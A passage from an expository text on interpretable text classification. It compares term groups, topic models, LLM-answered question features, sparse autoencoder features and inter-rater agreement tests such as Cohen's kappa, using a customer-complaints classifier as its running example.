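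The cluster would still be useful for prediction because its words occur in complaints, but they have nothing else in common. Telling a customer that her message counted as a complaint because it used "words found in complaints" gives her no reason she could dispute.

When there are more categories, two words with similar distributions across them are more likely to be related. Bekkerman and Allan used messages from 20 newsgroups. An earlier version with clusters of single words had reached 91.3% accuracy, slightly better than a bag of words, with a representation about a hundred times smaller. Adding bigrams raised accuracy to 91.8%, but the increase was within the margin of error. These experiments measured accuracy and size but did not test whether a person could name the clusters. Lewis's phrase clusters, formed in a similar way, had looked mostly accidental.

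A program can instead use embeddings to cluster words that appear in similar contexts. This would probably group "late" with "overdue", but it might well add "early" too, since "early" and "late" appear in much the same sentences about parcels. For the complaints classifier, a group containing both "early" and "late" would be worse than no group.

### Topics and the odd word out

A topic model also finds groups without human help, and it does not use the labels. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Training adjusts both to predict the words in the texts as well as possible. The leading words of one topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles were "computer", "technology", "system", "service", "site", "phone", "internet" and "machine". A classifier can use the share of each topic in a text as a feature.

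Researchers usually showed the most probable words of a few topics and asserted that the topics made sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion. The test adds an intruder to a topic's five most probable words. The intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another. A reader sees the six words in random order and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, readers can only guess.

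The experiment covered three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid workers judged each set of words. The researchers also measured statistical fit, meaning how well each model predicted articles not used in training.

The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, generally had the best fit. With 100 topics on Wikipedia, for example, it ranked the words that occurred in new articles 880th on average among its predictions, compared with 936th for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler and widely used model. Yet readers were worst at finding the intruders in the correlated model's topics and, in most cases, best at finding them in LDA's. Choosing a topic model by fit alone could therefore produce features that are harder to interpret.

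Chang and colleagues suggest that, because the correlated model's topics are related to one another, an intruder from a neighbouring topic may fit in too well for readers to spot. Some poor scores may therefore reflect a hard test rather than an incoherent topic. In other cases the topic was clearly at fault. One LDA topic listed "taxis" among political words, and seven out of eight readers picked "taxis" as the intruder.

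Even when a topic is coherent, its value for a message can be hard to trace to particular words. A reader can check DELAY by looking for its three terms in the message. In a topic model, every word belongs to every topic with some probability, and the model estimates a text's topic shares from all its words together. If a message has a value of 0.31 for a topic that someone has named "delivery", the reader can highlight words that are probable in that topic but cannot get 0.31 by counting them. Word intrusion tests only whether the topic's leading words belong together, so it doesn't check this value either.

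### Scoring a dictionary with a neural network

Lin and Morency went back to dictionaries and changed how a program measures the categories. Their method, SenteCon, uses a neural language model to turn every word in a category into an embedding and averages the results. It then computes an embedding for the whole text and compares the two:

value of a category = cosine similarity (embedding of the text, average embedding of the category's words)

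Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. A linear classifier receives one cosine similarity for each category. A variant, SenteCon+, averages the embeddings of sentences that contain the category's words and come from the kind of text the classifier will handle.

With this method, "My parcel still hasn't arrived" could get a high value for DELAY without containing any of its three words. "My late father's account" might get a low one, because the embedding depends on context. Lin and Morency tested this on five ambiguous words, including "bright", "hard" and "dark". The values for "dark" in a sentence were closer to those of words with the intended meaning (0.61 on average) than words with the other meaning (0.49). The other four words showed the same pattern.

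The values were compared with human ratings of how strongly 100 lines from *Friends* expressed each of LIWC's 52 categories, with six raters for each judgement. The table combines these ratings with the accuracy on film reviews.

| Features | Review sentences | Complete reviews | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC word counts | 67.8% | 76.7% | baseline |
| LIWC counts that include similar words | 78.7% | 81.4% | no significant difference |
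| SenteCon, general network | 86.5% | 84.2% | higher |
| SenteCon, network also trained on the task | 93.4% | 95.1% | lower |
| Embedding from the general network | 89.5% | 89.2% | not applicable |
| Embedding from the network also trained on the task | 93.4% | 95.1% | not applicable |

Lin and Morency conclude that SenteCon makes a neural network interpretable without reducing its accuracy. This is true of the version trained on the task, which was as accurate as the network. But on the *Friends* dialogue, where SenteCon's values could be checked against people's judgments, the values from this version agreed with those judgments less well than simple word counts did. A classifier using them could therefore give "anger" a large contribution for a text in which readers see little anger.

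The paper does not establish the cause. A plausible explanation is that training on the task pushes favourable and unfavourable reviews far apart in the embedding space. Comparing a review's embedding with almost any 52 fixed directions would then show which kind it is, whatever the directions were called. If so, high accuracy is not evidence that the names still describe the directions.

The version with the general network is arguably more interpretable, and Lin and Morency recommend a general network with SenteCon+ where agreement with people matters. Even then, the designer gives up a count that readers can check in exchange for a better fit. A reader who sees that DELAY has a value of 0.43 cannot verify that value by reading the message. As with Buckmann and Hill's embeddings, the reader can trace a prediction back only as far as the group, although here the group's value has a name.

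It is also unclear how much more accurate term groups are than words as features. On complete film reviews, SenteCon+ with the general network scored 86.3% using LIWC and 88.3% using a larger dictionary. Suvanto's linear classifier over words and short phrases scored 0.925 on film reviews. The collections and training procedures may differ, but a designer should try the traceable linear classifier first.

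The method in the second row of the table is a less drastic compromise. It counts a word in the text towards a category if the word is similar enough to one in the dictionary under that category. The method recovered more than half of SenteCon's accuracy gain on review sentences. A reader can still trace each count to words in the text and the dictionary, and can assess the one judgement involved, for instance that "postponed" is close enough to "delayed".

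*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* points out that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, whereas many relations between words are not. For example, "A blonde woman is walking" implies "A person is walking", but the reverse does not hold. When comparing two sentences, the paper's program therefore uses ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts, to sort the people and things in the second sentence into four groups: equivalent to or more general than something in the first, opposed to it, more specific, or unrelated. Some of the program's 17 features summarise these groups, and others measure patterns in embeddings.

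Logistic regression on these features was 96% accurate on pairs where the second sentence either followed from the first or contradicted it, two points below RoBERTa, a neural model from 2019. With neutral pairs included, accuracy was 83%. According to the paper's analysis, the features built on relations between words influenced the predictions most, and a reader can check many of those relations against the two sentences. The embedding measures, which helped mainly with neutral and contradictory pairs, can't be checked that way. The test sentences avoid idioms and complicated names, so customers' messages would probably reveal many more gaps in the database.

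## Features written as questions and answered by a language model

Dictionaries and databases have gaps because people have to fill them in advance. Question features avoid these gaps. The designer writes a question in plain language, a language model answers it for each text, and the answer becomes the feature's value. For the complaints classifier, the designer might ask, "Does the writer say something arrived after it was due?", and record 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table compares a careful reader's answers with the values of the features for the word "late" and the group DELAY.

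| Message | "late" | DELAY | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| My refund was not late this time, thank you. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I am writing about my late father's account. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| My parcel came three days after you promised. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| My parcel is overdue. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I know my payment is overdue, sorry. | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the question gives a better value than the word or the group. If the question replaced "late" at the same weight of +1.4, the classifier would label all three messages correctly.

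But an overdue parcel has not arrived, so the literal answer in the fourth row is no, and the classifier misses the complaint. The designer could instead ask, "Does the writer say that something they were expecting is late or came late?" The answer is then yes for the parcel and still no for the customer's payment, because the company, not the writer, is expecting it, whereas DELAY has the same value for both messages.

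A language model might also read the first wording loosely and answer yes for the overdue parcel. This would suit the designer, but the feature's meaning would no longer quite match its wording.

### From questions to a classifier

A designer can write every question by hand or let a language model do most of the work. The automatic version has four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, the categories and some labelled texts, and proposes a set of questions.
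2. A language model, often the same one, answers every question for every training text. The result is a table with one row per text and one column per question.
3. A program fits a linear classifier to this table, just as it would to word counts.
4. The program picks out texts that the classifier got wrong, and the language model proposes new questions that might separate them. The process then returns to step 2.

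Suppose the complaints classifier misses "You charged me twice for one pair of shoes." In step 4, the model might generate the question "Does the writer say they paid more than they owed?" The new question gets its own column and, after refitting, its own weight.

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, express the goal as one minimisation inside another:

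best questions = the set Q with the lowest value of [ minimum over all weights of (prediction error using the answers to Q + penalty on the weights) ]

Fitting the weights for a fixed set of questions is ordinary training. Choosing the questions is much harder, because a program can't adjust a question in small steps as it can a weight. Benara and colleagues therefore have a language model propose questions and then remove redundant ones with the elastic net. Logistic regression finds the best weights for any given set of questions, but nothing guarantees that the set is the best one.

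### From a radiologist's questions to generated ones

*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), an early system, classified chest X-ray reports using 105 features based on a radiologist's questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" Flan-T5, a language model that can run on a single graphics processor, answered the questions, and a logistic regression used the answers to assign 12 labels. The researchers also tested the method on three prediction tasks using hospital notes, such as whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

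The feature values were the probabilities that Flan-T5 gave to "yes". Using plain yes-or-no answers instead lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the task. (The AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random text from a category above a random text from outside it.) But probabilities are harder to check than plain answers, because a reader can tell whether a report describes an enlarged heart but can hardly tell whether the value should be 0.7.

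On all four tasks, the questions did worse than the neural network BERT and a linear classifier over 30,000 words, but better than a linear classifier limited to 100 words. McInerney and colleagues point out that X-ray reports often state the label explicitly, which favours word features. The radiologist had also marked which questions should matter for each label, and the learned weights agreed with these judgements better than chance for ten of the 12 labels.

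"Apical lucency" suggests air around the lung, which can make part of the lung collapse, yet its weight counted against the label for collapse. McInerney and colleagues speculate that radiologists who find something as urgent as air around the lung often don't report the collapse as well. If so, the weight reflects how radiologists write reports rather than how the two conditions are related.

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, automated the choice of features. In their Text Bottleneck Models, a language model proposes concepts, such as "food quality" for restaurant reviews, and assigns each text a category for each concept. A linear layer then makes the prediction. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), the texts with the highest loss after each round are used to generate further concepts. The method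 needed several GPT-4 queries per text, which *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) gives as the reason the original tests used only about 250 texts per dataset.

Cost is now much less of an obstacle. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) ran Text Bottleneck Models on ten tasks with 1,000 texts each, for one or two dollars per task. The models used two to nine concepts and had an average balanced accuracy of 0.707, compared with 0.658 for a linear classifier over a short list of words and 0.782 for a tree-based classifier over full embeddings.

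The concepts beat the word list on seven tasks, including all four that involved news topics. They did much worse at detecting deceptive reviews, scoring 0.605 against the word list's 0.740. Perhaps the clues to deception are small habits of wording that a language model wouldn't write questions about.

Benara and colleagues used questions to predict brain activity rather than to classify texts. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner, and GPT-4 wrote 674 questions about short passages, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" The answers predicted brain activity 26% better than an established set of 985 interpretable features, and 7% worse than the best opaque embedding. For one listener, just 29 questions predicted it better than the established set. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes a later method,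 from 2025, that groups similar texts and then asks a language model for questions that distinguish the groups.

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, tested generated features on five datasets. GPT-4o proposed features from 40 rows of a dataset, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini filled in their values, which cost between $0.72 and $3.26 per dataset. On four of the five datasets, classifiers using only these features were less accurate than classifiers using tf-idf words. The gap was 18 percentage points on bank customers' queries, where the classifier chose among 77 categories.

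On hate speech, the classifier using the generated features had an accuracy of 0.65. The one using words as features had an accuracy of 0.87, the same as labeling every sentence as not hateful. But the classifier using the generated features found 54% of the hateful sentences, compared with 14% for the one using words, so it may be more useful despite its lower accuracy.

The generated features scored higher only on food recalls, by 0.93 to 0.91. One of the most important features there was "hazard type", which was in effect the language model's guess at the category the classifier had to predict. Such a feature is a label paraphrase, meaning that it restates the category without explaining it.

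Balek and colleagues also asked 41 people to rate the relevance of 100 generated features. The average rating was clearly high for 27 and clearly low for only four. This is good evidence that the features sound sensible, but people did not rate the accuracy of their values. The features were readable, but the decision step was not, because the classifiers were mostly large collections of decision trees.

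### Ten questions revised over 15 rounds

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model made by Anthropic, write ten yes-or-no questions as features for each dataset and answer them for every text. They then made the predictions with a readable model, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

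After each round, the program showed Haiku which categories the classifier confused, how often each feature was present in each category, and how accuracy changed when each feature was removed. It told Haiku to keep the most important features and replace the others. The program accepted the new set only if it raised accuracy in fivefold cross-validation. Otherwise it kept the old set and showed Haiku the rejected one so Haiku would not repeat it. The search ran for 15 rounds.

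The researchers used three datasets. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and GoEmotions contains online comments in seven emotion categories. HELOC is a table of numbers from credit reports, which the researchers wrote out as text. The task is to predict whether a borrower is at risk of default on a credit line secured by their home. The researchers took 500 samples from each dataset, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and averaged accuracy over three such splits.

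| Method | AG News | GoEmotions | HELOC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (tf-idf) with logistic regression | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% | 57.9% |
| Ten questions written once | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 60.9% |
| Ten questions after evolution | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| Haiku names the category directly | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

Evolution raised accuracy by 6.3 points on GoEmotions and 3.7 on HELOC, but lowered it by 1.4 on AG News. Butler and colleagues explain that evolution helps most when category names don't reveal what separates the categories. Haiku can identify sports news without feedback, and its direct answers on AG News beat every other method by at least seven points. Most of the improvement came from the first few accepted sets, so Butler and colleagues recommend five to ten rounds.

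The test sets are too small to settle the closer comparisons. With 100 texts, an accuracy of 41% has a standard error of about five points. Averaging three splits reduces this to about three at best, so the 2.3-point lead over direct classification on GoEmotions could easily be chance. If the splits came from the same 500 texts as the search, some test texts were also used to select the questions, which would inflate the evolved set's accuracy.

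The lead over word features is larger, at 9.7 points on GoEmotions and 6.7 on HELOC, but 400 training texts are very few for a classifier with a weight for every word. In McInerney and colleagues' experiments, small sets of questions stopped improving after relatively little training data, while larger models continued to improve. The lead over word features might therefore shrink or disappear with more training texts.

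Some of the evolved questions are also close to term groups. The one with the largest weight on GoEmotions is whether a comment contains words related to worry, and it lists "nervous", "worried", "anxious", "scared" and "terrified". The instructions encouraged this, because they required Haiku to propose features that it could extract directly, such as specific words or phrases, and to avoid subjective judgements. A program could search for those five words without a language model, and it would be useful to know how much that would reduce accuracy.

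The paper's account of how evolution changed the questions is less reliable than its accuracy figures, because it reports in one place that two of the original ten HELOC features survived and in another that seven did.

### What the questions added on credit risk

Butler and colleagues single out HELOC, where Haiku's direct answers were no better than guessing. Haiku labelled 77% to 85% of borrowers "at risk", depending on the split, so its recall was 0.80 to 0.84 for at-risk borrowers but only 0.14 to 0.26 for the others. The classifier built on evolved questions performed much more evenly across the two groups. Butler and colleagues argue that overall accuracy hid this bias and that the interpretable features exposed it.

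Finding the bias didn't require the readable features, however. Recall for each category depends only on the correct and predicted labels, so anyone can calculate it even for an opaque classifier. An accuracy of 50.7% on a test set split evenly between two categories should also have raised suspicion.

Haiku classified the borrowers directly, without training on labelled examples, while the logistic regression learned from 400. This probably accounts for much of why the logistic regression was more even. Training adjusts the intercept until the errors (correct label minus probability) add up to zero, so the average predicted probability in the training set equals the actual share of at-risk borrowers. This holds for any features, including embeddings, so the readable features don't explain the difference.

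The questions gave readable reasons for each decision. The feature with the largest weight was whether the "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden", a measure of credit-card and similar debt, exceeded 40. A credit officer can check that number and correct the answer if it is wrong. Haiku's direct verdict includes no comparable answer to check. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Butler and colleagues suggest that such features could supply those reasons, but acknowledge that their legal validity would need further checks.

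HELOC was originally a table, so a simple formula could test whether a number exceeds 40. The language model was useful for proposing thresholds but unnecessary for applying them. The word classifier was a weak baseline because a bag of words treats "41" and "42" as unrelated. Butler and colleagues did not include the obvious comparison, a logistic regression or a small decision tree over the original numbers.

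### The opacity moves to the extraction step

A reader can see how a program got the value of a word feature, but for a question feature the reader sees only the question and the answer, not how a neural network with billions of weights produced that answer. Wang and colleagues object that a Text Bottleneck Model contains several smaller classifications, "each as opaque as the original label". McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has the same problem.

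Suppose a language model is asked whether the message "My refund was not late this time" says something came late, and it wrongly answers yes. The classifier adds 1.4 to the score, and the display shows "says something came late: +1.4". The arithmetic is correct, and the reader can see that the answer is wrong. But the reader can't tell whether the error came from the word "not", the wording of the question or something else in the message, so they can't predict which other messages the model will get wrong.

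The objection is strongest when a question nearly restates the label. If the designer asks, "Is this message a complaint?", the linear classifier merely repeats the language model's answer. McInerney and colleagues give a less obvious example from predicting deaths in hospital. The question "Is the patient at risk of death?" would probably predict well, but the reader would not know which parts of the record led to the answer.

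A language model's answer to a narrow question can reflect a broader judgement. Balek and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 judge whether the abstracts of research articles contained grammatical errors. Its answers had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of an ordinary grammar checker, but 0.22 with experts' grades for the articles. The checker's answers had almost no correlation with the grades. The checker may work poorly on scientific prose. But Llama 2 may also have reported errors in abstracts that seemed weak for other reasons, in which case the grammar feature partly measured overall quality.

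Errors of this kind don't average out. When Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of questions, the worst result was for "Is the input about math research?" The texts that weren't about math research came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and usually contained numbers and mathematical notation. The models answered yes for most of these texts and scored close to chance. Newer models would probably do better, but a classifier that used these answers as an "about mathematics" feature would have learned a weight for whether a text contains formulas.

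### Checking answers, asking for quotations and using rules

One reply is that a reader can check an answer without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a reader can tell from the text whether the writer mentions a late delivery, but can't check a number in an embedding this way. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, a question is simulatable if readers' answers usually match the model's.

McInerney and colleagues describe a case where checking worked well. The classifier had labelled a report as showing edema (fluid in the lungs), but the dataset's label was negative. The radiologist confirmed that the features with the largest contributions described the report accurately, reread the report and concluded that the classifier was right.

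McInerney and colleagues recommend questions whose answers a reader can verify in the patient's record, such as whether the heart is enlarged, over questions that call for a prediction, such as whether the patient may die. They also warn that busy clinicians may accept the model's answers without checking them.

A "no" takes more work to check than a "yes", because the reader has to go through the whole text. This hardly matters for a short customer message, but it does for a long hospital record. The model may also not have processed the whole record. *CHiLL* split each record into pieces of up to 512 tokens and used at most four of them, so a "no" could mean that the relevant passage came later.

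Asking for quotations would make checking faster. The designer can require the model to copy the passage that supports each "yes", and a program can confirm that the passage occurs in the text. If the model quoted "not late this time" to support a "yes", a clerk would spot the mistake at once. Butler and colleagues' prompt asked for only ones and zeros, and one of Balek and colleagues' prompts told the model not to explain its answer, so both would need only a small change.

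A quotation can show that the model's answer is correct, but not that the quoted passage caused it, since the model could produce the answer for another reason and then find a sentence that supports it. A quotation is therefore closer to a post hoc explanation than to a feature's contribution to a linear classifier's score. A "no" answer usually can't be supported this way, because there is no passage to quote.

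A more thorough reply is to use the language model only to help design the features. Wang and colleagues do this in LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, which matched Text Bottleneck Models in average accuracy. Some of its features are regular expressions, patterns that a program matches against the text, such as one that finds a final game score. These give the same value every time. Its other features are written reading instructions, which a person or a language model still has to apply, so a person can fully follow the extraction step only for the regular expressions.

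Replacing the model with a pattern also loses some of the accuracy gained by asking a question. For the question about lateness, the designer could use a rule that looks for "late", "delayed" or "overdue" without "not" directly before it. The rule handles the refund message correctly, but it fails on the messages about the late father, the parcel that came three days after the promised date and the customer's own payment. A pattern may be good enough for some questions, and the designer can check by comparing its values with the model's answers on the training texts.

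Benara and colleagues replaced the large model with a smaller network that answers all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched the large model's 88.5% of the time, and predictions of brain activity were nearly as accurate. This saves a lot of computing, but the extraction step is as opaque as before and has a second source of error.

A language model's answers work best as features when the texts are short and the questions are concrete. In those cases, asking the model ten questions is clearly better than asking it for the label, because a reader can check each answer. A word classifier is still more transparent, because the reader can also see how each feature value was computed.

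### Features learned first and named afterwards

Questions can only capture differences that a person or a language model wrote a question about. A program can instead learn features from the texts, and the features can be named afterward. Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that supplies the features in the detector of machine-written text described earlier.

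The starting point is an embedding or another list of a network's internal numbers. The usual explanation for why these numbers have no clear meaning is that the network represents many more concepts than it has numbers, so each number plays a part in several concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) gives the formula:

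x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here x is the original list, x₀ is a constant list, and each d is a direction of length 1. The activation f(x) shows how strongly a direction is present in the text. It is never negative and usually zero. Training adjusts the directions to reproduce x accurately, with a penalty that favours few active directions.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has two numbers, x₀ is zero, and the autoencoder has the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can write a message's embedding (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B or as 2 × C. Both reproduce the embedding exactly, but the activations add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a penalty on their sum favours C alone. If the other messages with a high activation for C all mention refunds, a person can name the direction "refund", although neither of the original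 numbers stood for refunds.

Movva and colleagues turned this into a way of finding features for a prediction task in 2025, with a method called HypotheSAEs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns each text's embedding into a long list of activations.
2. A statistical model such as the lasso selects the features that best predict the label.
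3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that do not activate it at all, and describes the difference in a sentence.

The lasso may select different features when the sample changes, as it may when the features are words. With the method in the 2026 paper, researchers can also select features while holding other known properties constant. The company could use this to look for features that separate complaints from other messages about the same courier, so that a feature that only identifies an unreliable courier would not be selected.

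If a language model answers a question feature incorrectly, the wrong value enters the score. Giving the wrong name to a feature that has already been learned doesn't change the score, but it misleads the reader about what the feature detects. For example, the model might name a feature "mentions a refund" when the feature responds to any mention of money. "Mentions a refund" could then contribute to the score of a message about a gift card that does not mention a refund.

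In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers over sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over simple baselines that used the network's activations directly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of sparse autoencoders, accepts that many other methods work well when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. It argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought of, and it presents HypotheSAEs as one of two successful examples.

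Social scientists have taken up this use. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder trained on a separate collection of texts, so there is no need to train one on the texts under study. A company with only 1,000 messages would probably have to do the same.

For the complaints classifier, a sparse autoencoder would be more useful for suggesting features than for supplying their values. Suppose one of its features predicts complaints, and the language model describes it as "the writer has contacted the company before". The designer can turn this into the question "Does the writer say they have already contacted us about this?", have a model answer it for every message, and refit the classifier with those answers in place of the activations. If accuracy falls, the activations contained useful information that the description left out. If accuracy holds,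 the classifier has a feature that no one had thought to ask about and that a customer can check against her own message.

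## Testing whether a feature means what its name says

A customer can check a question feature against her own message only if careful readers would agree on the answer. The question "Does the writer sound frustrated?" sounds natural but doesn't determine which texts have the feature. Two clerks could both understand the message "This is the third time I am writing" and still disagree, one answering yes because people don't like having to write three times, and the other answering no because the sentence only states a fact.

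Word intrusion tests only a topic's list of words, so it would not reveal this problem. A more direct test is to give two people the same definition and texts, have them work separately, and compare their answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of matching answers can mislead, because two people who never read the texts would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

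kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of texts on which the two would be expected to match if each gave as many yes answers as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two clerks read the same 100 messages and record whether each writer says something is late and whether the writer threatens to switch to a competitor.

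| | Says something is late | Threatens to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Both clerks answer yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first answers yes | 8 | 4 |
| Only the second answers yes | 7 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| **Kappa** | **0.70** | **0.29** |

For lateness, the first clerk answers yes 48 times and the second 47 times, so chance agreement is 0.48 × 0.47 + 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.50. For threats, each answers yes six times, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.89. If the clerks had answered at random at these rates, they would have agreed on about 89 of the 100 messages about threats, so their actual agreement on 92 is only slightly more than chance.

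Researchers usually describe kappa values with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *LAMUS* (2026), which labels sentences from American court cases, reproduces this scale and reports common minimums of 0.67 for language datasets and 0.70 for legal ones. These cut-offs are conventions, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the same scale, describes the scale's categories as arbitrary.

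### Rare features

Some statisticians attribute results like the one for threats to a fault in kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials. The raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04, because nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues suggest always using a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. With AC1, the result for lateness stays at 0.70, but the result for threats rises from 0.29 to 0.91.

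This would be bad advice for the complaints classifier. The second clerk confirmed only two of the six threats that the first clerk found, so a customer whose message counted as a threat has good reason to want a second opinion. The designer can see this problem from the low kappa, but not from an AC1 of 0.91.

The same is true when both raters are careful. Suppose each rater is right on 90% of the messages that have the feature and 90% of those that don't, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of messages. Kappa is 0.64 if half the messages have the feature, but 0.25 if one in twenty does. In the second case, about two thirds of each rater's yes answers are mistakes, so a yes really is less trustworthy.

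A more serious weakness is that kappa is unstable when a feature is rare. If the clerks had agreed on one more threat instead of disagreeing about it, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts and a language model classified 50 reasoning traces. Kappa was near or below zero for two categories that no rater had used more than four times, even though the raters' counts were close. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also shows that kappa can be negative even when raw agreement is high. Testing a rare feature therefore requires many more texts than testing a common one.

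### Testing features before the classifier uses them

Researchers often measure agreement between raters after building a classifier, but Wang and colleagues made it a condition for using a feature. They call a feature interpretable if it meets two criteria, conceptual clarity and label disentanglement. Conceptual clarity means that independent raters who apply the feature's definition should agree beyond chance. Label disentanglement means that the feature should not merely paraphrase the category.

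Their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, works in four steps:

1. It matches training texts that have opposite labels, such as a complaint and another message, and shows them to a language model.
2. The model proposes features that might explain the difference. Lexical features are search patterns, and semantic features are written instructions that a reader has to apply.
3. Two other language models, from different companies, apply each definition separately. The method rejects the feature if their kappa is below 0.70.
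4. It keeps a feature only if the feature helps to predict what the features already chosen leave unexplained, measured on held-out texts.

Why 0.70? Wang and colleagues connect kappa to the share of wrong feature values. Suppose that every text has a true value for the feature, that half the texts have the feature, and that each rater gets the value wrong with probability e, independently of the other. The raters match when both are right or both are wrong:

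observed agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Chance agreement is 0.5, so the definition of kappa gives

kappa = (1 − 2e)²

e = (1 − √kappa) / 2

With a kappa of 0.70, e is 0.08, or about eight wrong values in 100 texts. If the feature appears in more or less than half of the texts, the same error rate produces a lower kappa, so the formula gives an upper limit on e. For the clerks who were right 90% of the time, it gives exactly 10% for the common feature but overestimates the error rate as 25% for the rare one.

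The derivation assumes that raters are equally likely to err whatever the true value is, and that their errors are independent. The second assumption is much less plausible for language models, because different companies train them on overlapping text. If both models read "not late" as a report of lateness, their kappa could be 1 and the formula would imply no errors, even though every message with that phrase got the wrong value.

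High agreement between models is also easy to find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven language models sorted 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests by type, and every pair had a kappa above 0.9. A designer could therefore swap one model for another without changing many values, but the values could still be wrong, because a mistake common to all seven wouldn't lower kappa.

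### Features that restate the category

A label paraphrase such as "is a complaint" can easily pass an agreement test, since two people would probably agree on which messages are complaints. To find such features, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each feature's values and the correct labels, and counted a feature as a near-paraphrase if the correlation was above 0.60.

Their clearest case came from a Text Bottleneck Model, the earlier kind of classifier in which a language model proposes the concepts and fills in their values. The task was to separate sports news from other news. One concept, "mention of athlete or sports team", had a correlation of 0.94 with the label. Used alone, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.972, against 0.980 for the complete classifier. The language model had in effect already sorted the articles, so the linear classifier added very little.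 The "hazard type" feature that Balek and colleagues generated for food recalls worked in a similar way.

Still, "mention of athlete or sports team" has some merit as a feature, because a reader can point to a team's name in the text and can't do the same for "is sports news". The correlation of 0.94 may mean that articles in this collection that mention teams are nearly always sports articles, which would make the feature a very good reason for classifying an article as sports. But the language model could also have marked the feature as present in anything that looked like sports news. To find out, someone would have to read articles that mention a team but aren't sports news, such as a business report on the sale of a football club, and check whether the model marked the feature as present.

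A correlation threshold can reject good features. If every complaint in a given month concerned late parcels, the feature "says something is late" would fail the test. A threshold can also let through paraphrases of the label. On a sarcasm detection task, none of the bottleneck model's six concepts had a correlation above 0.60 with the label. But when 38 people rated the features from all ten tasks for how far they gave away the answer, four of these six received the worst possible rating. One was "mock sincerity", which is nearly a definition of sarcasm. The language model probably could not detect mock sincerity reliably, so the feature correlated too weakly with the label for the threshold to catch it.

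The features from Wang and colleagues' own method did better on both tests. The raters judged them less revealing of the answer on all ten tasks, by up to 2.17 points on a five-point scale. The bottleneck models had a concept above the 0.60 threshold on four tasks, while the new method had none, even though the researchers had switched off its paraphrase filter to see whether it needed one. However, "Standard bio template", a feature the method found in loan applications, had a correlation of 0.59 and would have counted as a near-paraphrase if the threshold had been 0.55.

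### What the two criteria cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared eight methods on ten binary classification tasks. Four of the tasks involved identifying whether an article from the same news collection belonged to a particular section, such as sport or business. The bottleneck models had a near-paraphrase only on these four tasks. The last two columns of the table show the average published scores for the news tasks and for the other six, which included deceptive reviews, loan applications and sarcasm.

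| Features | All ten tasks | Four news tasks | Other six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
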